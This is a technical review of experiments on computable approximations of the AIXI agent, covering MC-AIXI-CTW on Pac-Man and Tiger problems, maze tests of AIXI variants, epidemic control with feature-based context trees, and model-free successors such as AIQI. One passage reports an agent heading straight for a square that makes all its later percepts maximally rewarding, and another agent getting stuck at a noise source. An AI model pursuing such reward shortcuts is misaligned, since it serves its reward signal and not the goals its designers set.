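Veness and colleagues replaced ρUCT with a much simpler planner to find out what the search tree contributes. This planner runs many simulations for each possible action, starting with that action and continuing at random, and then picks the action with the best average. It looks as far ahead as ρUCT and uses the same number of simulations, but it plans only the first action.

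The choice of planner made little difference in most domains. The two planners had identical scores in Kuhn poker, the 4×4 grid and the four-cell maze, and were within 0.03 of each other in Tiger, tic-tac-toe and the cheese maze. In rock-paper-scissors, the simpler planner scored 0.20 and the other scored 0.25. The simpler planner failed completely only in Extended Tiger, where it scored −0.97 and the other scored 3.97.

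The rules of the two tiger problems explain the difference. In ordinary Tiger, an agent that has heard enough can open the right door immediately, so it only has to compare single actions. In Extended Tiger, it must stand up first. The simpler planner evaluates each action as if random moves will follow, and a random move after standing up is as likely to open the tiger's door, for −100, as the door with the gold, for 30. It therefore gives standing up a low value even when the agent knows where the tiger is. Its score of −0.97 is about what an agent gets by always listening. With ρUCT, the agent can find the sequence of listening twice, standing up and opening a door, which takes up its full horizon of four cycles.

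Veness and colleagues conclude that in their "modest set of test domains" an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. *Context Tree Maximizing* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) supports this. It replaced the mixture with the single best context tree and the planner with Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state and does no search. The resulting agent found equally good policies on six problems, including Pac-Man, in about a tenth of the time. The 2011 results are therefore good evidence for the original agent's learning method, but most of the evidence for its planning method comes from Extended Tiger.

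The random rollouts are an obvious place to improve the planner. In a preliminary trial, Veness and colleagues used context tree weighting to predict which actions the agent itself would choose, and drew the rollout actions from these predictions. They tested this in the cheese maze, where the agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 10 for finding the cheese. In the preprint's version of the trial, an agent with 100 simulations and random rollouts averaged about −1 per cycle, no better than wandering without ever finding the cheese. With learned rollouts, its average ended above zero, so it must have been finding the cheese in fewer than 11 steps on average. The other problems gave similar results.

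### Pac-Man

Pac-Man is by far the largest of the nine problems, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent moves through a 17×17 maze whose layout it does not know. Four ghosts wander at random until they come within five squares of the agent, then chase it for a short time. At the start of each game, every empty square has a 50% chance of containing a food pellet.

The agent receives only 16 bits of observation and the reward. Four bits show which neighbouring squares are walls, four whether a ghost is in sight in each direction, and four whether food is. Three more indicate the smell of food within two, three or four squares, and the last shows whether a power pill is active. The agent loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. It gains 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. It looked four cycles ahead and remembered slightly less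 than the last four.

The agent's average reward rose with experience, up to 250,000 cycles, and with more search, as Veness and colleagues increased the number of simulations from 500 to 5,000. They published the scores only as graphs. *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States* (Hamilton, Fard and Pineau, 2013) puts them at between −1 and 1 per cycle after about 50,000 cycles, depending on the settings, and between 1 and 1.5 after about 250,000. If nothing else affects the score, an average of 1 to 1.5 means eating a pellet every four or five moves.

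Veness and colleagues watched the agent play and reported that it had learned to avoid walls, find food with its limited senses and run away from ghosts. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby, as one would expect with such a short horizon. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and neither had an earlier version after 2.5 million cycles, so more experience alone may not be enough. The published list of rewards includes none for catching a ghost, so the agent may have had little to gain from chasing them.

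These results show that the agent improved steadily, but not whether it came close to optimal, because nobody knows the best possible score. Veness and colleagues therefore had to scale the Pac-Man scores in their 2010 paper against an estimate of the optimum.

The task is also easier than the size of the maze suggests. Hamilton and colleagues tested a controller with no memory, which treats each observation as the complete state. With about 50,000 cycles of experience, it averaged −0.2, well within MC-AIXI-CTW's range for that amount. They concluded that the game is "not strongly partially observable", since the agent can see most of its rewards coming. The comparison is rough because their controller was trained to maximise the total reward per game. MC-AIXI-CTW also did better than this controller when given five times the experience.

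Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, came to a similar view when they ran the agent again. They argued that good play takes only one or two past observations, and that a shorter memory and horizon might even help. They also found the original settings hard to reproduce. On eight cores, the agent took 60 hours to complete 100,000 cycles and then ran out of memory at 32 gigabytes, although Veness and colleagues had reached 250,000 cycles on a machine with 24 gigabytes. Even if the time per cycle is constant, the context trees grow by up to 2,600 nodes per cycle, or 260 million in 100,000 cycles. With half the context depth and half the horizon, the agent completed 350,000 cycles in about 50 hours. Daswani and colleagues' own agent, which used Q-learning on a few selected bits of the history, performed comparably on a single core in 17.5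 hours, with 0.4 gigabytes of memory.

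## Later approximations and the limits they met

Most later agents are versions of MC-AIXI-CTW with one part replaced. The largest set of experiments on AIXI's theoretical variants used the same planner but changed almost everything else.

### AIXI and its variants in a maze

AIXI can stop exploring too early and settle permanently for less than the best reward. Theorists have proposed several variants to fix this, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) was the first paper to compare them in experiments.

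In the standard test used by Aslanides and colleagues, the agent starts in the corner of a 10×10 maze that contains one reward dispenser. It loses 1 point for each move and 10 for hitting a wall, and each cycle on the dispenser gives it 100 points with probability 0.75. The agent sees only which neighbouring squares are walls, so the dispenser looks like any other square until it gives a reward. The agents planned with ρUCT, using a horizon of 6 cycles and 600 simulations per action. The results are averages over 50 runs of each agent.

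The agents used hand-built models of such mazes instead of context trees. These models could not list every possible maze, since even a 6×6 grid with two kinds of square has $2^{36}$, or about 70 billion, layouts. The narrower of the two model classes gives the agent the complete map except for the dispenser's position, which leaves 100 candidate environments. The broader one treats each square as a separate unknown, so the agent must also learn where the walls are, how many dispensers there are and how often they give reward.

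AIXI effectively stopped exploring after about 150 cycles with either class, but it covered much more of the maze with the broader one. Once the agent receives a reward under the narrower class, it knows where the only dispenser is and stays there for good. With the broader class, it learns nothing about the other squares from a reward, so it may leave to look for something better. It is unclear which class led to more reward. Aslanides and colleagues report that the agent did significantly better with the broader class, whereas *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), the master's thesis that introduced the software, reports a lower average reward with that class.

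The prior also made a large difference. In a maze where the dispenser always gives a reward, AIXI with equal prior weights did clearly worse than an agent that tested the dispenser's possible positions in a fixed order, starting near the entrance. With equal weights, AIXI went deep into the maze, where most of the unvisited squares were, before it had finished checking the nearby ones. The fixed order happened to suit this maze, though, and the same agent failed when rewards were random and one missing reward could not rule out a square.

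AIXI's own prior has a similar weakness, because program lengths depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. Any such machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, and even a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Because the translator's length is fixed, theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, but Aslanides and colleagues cite a proof by Leike and Hutter that a bad prior can make AIXI perform badly even in the long run. For example, an agent that starts almost certain that every unfamiliar action leads to disaster may never try one, and so never find out that it was wrong.

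### Why the better guarantee gave worse results

Thompson sampling, one of the variants, draws a single environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best plan for it for a while, and then draws again. Its average performance provably approaches the optimum in a very general class of environments, which is not true of AIXI. In the maze, it did worse than AIXI but better than Q-learning with random exploration. Aslanides reports that in 50 runs it never found the dispenser before cycle 50.

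Under the narrower model class, each sampled environment has the dispenser on one particular square. The best plan is to go there and wait, which is a slow way to search a maze. If the square is more than six moves away, no plan reaches the reward and the agent does nothing useful. AIXI plans with all the candidate environments at once, so it keeps moving towards squares it has not visited. When both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of 10, the gap between them narrowed, because simulating one environment takes less computation than simulating the whole mixture.

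The guarantee for Thompson sampling assumes that the agent can carry out the best plan for the environment it has sampled. In these experiments, each reward counted 1% less than one a cycle earlier, so a planning horizon of six cycles covered only about 6% of the total weight of future rewards. Covering 95% would take about 300 cycles. The guarantee also applies only in the limit, so it does not reliably predict how agents with such short horizons will rank against each other.

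Theoretical predictions about what an agent will seek proved more accurate. Theorists had warned that an agent rewarded for seeing improbable percepts would get stuck at a source of random noise. In Aslanides's experiments, such an agent did get stuck, while an agent rewarded for learning about its environment explored normally. He also gave AIXI a maze with a square that would make all its later percepts maximally rewarding. The agent looked for the dispenser as usual until that square was within six moves, then went straight to the square.

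### Logical features instead of recent bits

In 2022, Yang-Zhao and colleagues presented Φ-AIXI-CTW, which changes the model class. Its context tree branches on yes-or-no features of the whole history, such as whether the infection rate has passed a certain level. A single feature can express a rule such as "the last 20 bits contain an odd number of ones", which would take a suffix tree about a million leaves.

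Someone must supply the features, and the agent then chooses among them. It repeatedly takes a small random subset, estimates which combinations of feature values and actions make each reward likely, and drops the features that don't affect the estimate. It keeps the features that survive most often. The average over trees is exact, but it covers only trees built from those features.

The main test was controlling a simulated epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections, taken from email data. In each cycle, the agent sees a positive test, a negative test or no result for each person. At two bits per person, one observation would take 2,266 bits, more than 20 times the largest context depth used in 2011. The agent can do nothing, quarantine some share of the best-connected people for one cycle, or vaccinate a fifth of the population. It loses points for quarantines, vaccinations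 and positive tests, and gains 2 points per person for ending the epidemic.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues generated 1,489 candidate features, mostly about infection rates in parts of the network and the agent's recent actions. They gave the same features to U-Tree and PARSS, a similar method. Φ-AIXI-CTW improved steadily with experience while the other two did not improve, probably because both add features one at a time and this problem requires many together. Φ-AIXI-CTW also adapted to the vaccine's strength, quarantining people almost constantly when it was weak and mostly vaccinating when it was strong.

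The agent did not learn that a third vaccination has no effect. None of the features isolated how often a group had already been vaccinated, so the agent could not tell a useful dose from a wasted one. If vaccination had usually helped at the current infection rate, the agent vaccinated again. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expect better domain knowledge to solve this, which is plausible, but a person would have to notice the gap first. The feature selection method also mattered, as the agent's reward fell during training when they used a standard random forest instead.

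### Adding knowledge while the agent runs

Φ-AIXI-CTW chooses its features once, at the start. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) removed this restriction with an agent called DynamicHedgeAIXI. The agent holds several models, each a complete mixture over feature trees, and weights them by how well they have predicted rewards. A human operator can add new models at any time.

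A new model has no record of predictions, so the agent gives it the weight it would have if it had predicted exactly as well as the whole group so far. If it predicts better than the others from then on, it soon dominates. When memory is full, the agent discards the model with the lowest weight.

The agent chooses an action by averaging the values that its models assign to each one, where each model's value assumes that the agent will then follow that model's own plan. This is simpler than AIXI's expectimax, but it ignores the value of finding out which model is right. The accompanying theorem compares the agent's value estimates with those of the best sequence of models the agent has received. The bound on the total squared error grows with the number of switches in that sequence and only logarithmically with the number of models. It does not guarantee good results if all the models are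 bad.

In the experiments, a program played the part of the human, replacing the weakest model with a new one every 4,000 steps. At first only 5% of a model's features were informative, and this share rose by five percentage points with each replacement. Over five runs, DynamicHedgeAIXI far outperformed U-Tree and PARSS in epidemic control and in a small taxi game. In rock-paper-scissors, where two features are enough, U-Tree learned more steadily, though DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually played optimally.

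These results show that the agent makes good use of better models when given them, but not that a person could supply those models. Yang-Zhao and colleagues admit that the approach places "a huge burden of learning" on the human expert. In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), two of whom had helped to design the agent, still called it the best direct approximation of AIXI.

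### Replacing the planner with self-prediction

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that learns a model of its own behaviour alongside its model of the environment. It estimates how much reward would follow if it took a given action and then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate and adds that choice to the data about itself, which gradually improves the behaviour it predicts. Like AIXI, it is an ideal agent that no computer can run.

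Catt and colleagues gave a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but it needs assumptions that later researchers rejected. A theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) implies that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. It can fail to do so when the agent's predictions about its own behavior are self-confirming. For example, if a reward takes ten steps to reach and the agent expects to give up after two, the first step looks worthless, so the agent never takes it and never reaches the reward, as it predicted.

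Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repaired the result by making the agent act at random in a small share of cycles. The agent then eventually comes within a small margin of the optimum if its model classes contain both the true environment and its own policy. The second condition is hard to meet because the policy depends on the model that must contain it. Theorists satisfy it with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may consult the oracle themselves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also uses such oracles in its theorems on Self-AIXI.

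Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment either. It predicts its return, meaning the total discounted reward over the next few cycles, directly from the history and the action it is considering. It takes the action with the highest expected return, except when it occasionally acts at random.

An agent can calculate a return only after receiving all the rewards it depends on. With a horizon of four cycles, the return from cycle 17 depends on the rewards of cycles 17 to 20. An agent about to act in cycle 21 therefore knows that return, but not yet the returns from cycles 18 to 20. AIQI handles this delay by using four predictors in turn. The predictor for cycle 21 reads a history that includes the returns from cycles 17, 13, 9 and so on, and predicts the return from cycle 21.

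Kim and Lee prove that AIQI, with suitable settings, eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best achievable value. Agents that never act at random, including AIXI, cannot guarantee this for small margins. The proof for AIQI again requires the predictors' model class to contain the truth about the agent's own returns. AIQI also has a weakness that AIXI lacks. If it learns from records of someone else's behaviour, it learns what actions were worth to that person. If that person usually made mistakes partway through a profitable sequence of moves, AIQI will avoid starting it.

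### AIQI-CTW against MC-AIXI-CTW

AIQI-CTW, the implemented version of AIQI, predicts returns with context tree weighting. Kim and Lee compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the 2011 problems, with eight runs each. For the same computing time, AIQI-CTW did better on all three, since it makes one set of predictions per action instead of simulating hundreds of futures. They published the rewards only as graphs.

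The two agents had very different settings:

| Setting | MC-AIXI-CTW | AIQI-CTW |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
| Learning period | 5,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
| Simulations per action, rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker | 200 | none |
| Simulations per action, 4×4 grid | 40 | none |
| Random actions after 5,000 cycles, rock-paper-scissors | about 95% | about 61% |

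The last row follows from the exploration rates that Kim and Lee list. At those rates, MC-AIXI-CTW made random moves for almost its entire learning period in rock-paper-scissors. In 2011, it had used 5,000 simulations per action to play that game optimally, and 500 in the grid. In Kuhn poker, it had needed 5 million cycles of experience, 500 times as many as it got here.

Kim and Lee cut the runs and the grid simulations to limit computing time, and they note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The comparison is good evidence that AIQI-CTW needs less computation on small problems. It does not show which agent learns more from the same experience, or how well AIQI-CTW would do on a problem such as Extended Tiger, where performance depended on planning several steps ahead.

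### Neural networks as universal predictors

Context trees can express only a small part of what programs can. *Learning Universal Predictors* tried to approximate AIXI's sum over all programs more closely by training neural networks to imitate it. The networks learned to predict the next symbol in the output of random programs, which were limited in length and running time. A trained network's parameters stay fixed, so it has to infer from the sequence what kind of program produced it.

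This training has a precise connection to Bayesian mixtures. If $\xi$ is the mixture that generates the data and $\rho$ is the network's predictor, the average loss over a sequence is

$$\text{loss}(\rho)=H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

where $H(\xi)$ is the unavoidable uncertainty in the data and $D$ is the divergence of the network from the mixture. The loss is lowest when the network predicts exactly as the mixture does, although it never calculates the weight of any program. The experiments suggested that networks can learn such general strategies, but they tested prediction only, without an agent that acts.

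A real network never reaches the minimum training loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much the remaining gap can harm its predictions. Suppose a network predicts perfectly except after one opening that has a probability of one in a million, where it guesses the next 10,000 bits with a fair coin. This adds at most 0.01 bits to its training loss, so the fault would barely affect training. In an environment that always begins with that opening, the network's predictions of all 10,000 bits would be no better than chance.

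This is the same $1/w$ penalty that Suwandi found for agents, but Li and Teng also prove that the extra error, averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights, is at most a constant times the gap in training loss. If test environments are at most $C$ times as likely as they were in training, the bound grows roughly in proportion to $C$. A learned predictor can therefore score very well on average and still fail badly in rare environments, and extra training data from those environments should help.

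*From AGI to ASI* extends the idea to today's large language models, suggesting that their pretraining on internet text can be viewed as a resource-limited approximation of universal prediction. Following AIXI's formula would then mean adding explicit search and planning to the pretrained model. This is an analogy, because internet text is not a sample of random programs and no theorem shows how close such a model comes to AIXI's mixture. The paper calls its arguments for taking the current approach much further "neither complete nor conclusive".

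### Two judgements of the programme

In 2022, Yang-Zhao and colleagues called their epidemic results "another piece of strong evidence" that AIXI "can eventually lead to practically useful agents". *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, is more reserved. It calls brute-force approximations impractical, along with versions that favour fast programs to make AIXI computable. It lists MC-AIXI-CTW separately, as a more sophisticated approach and a sign of some progress. But it also says that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive, and that the theory of universal AI has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

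The epidemic results are compatible with both views. The agent handled a problem far beyond what its 2011 predecessor could handle, but it relied on features that people had written for that one problem and failed where those features left something out.
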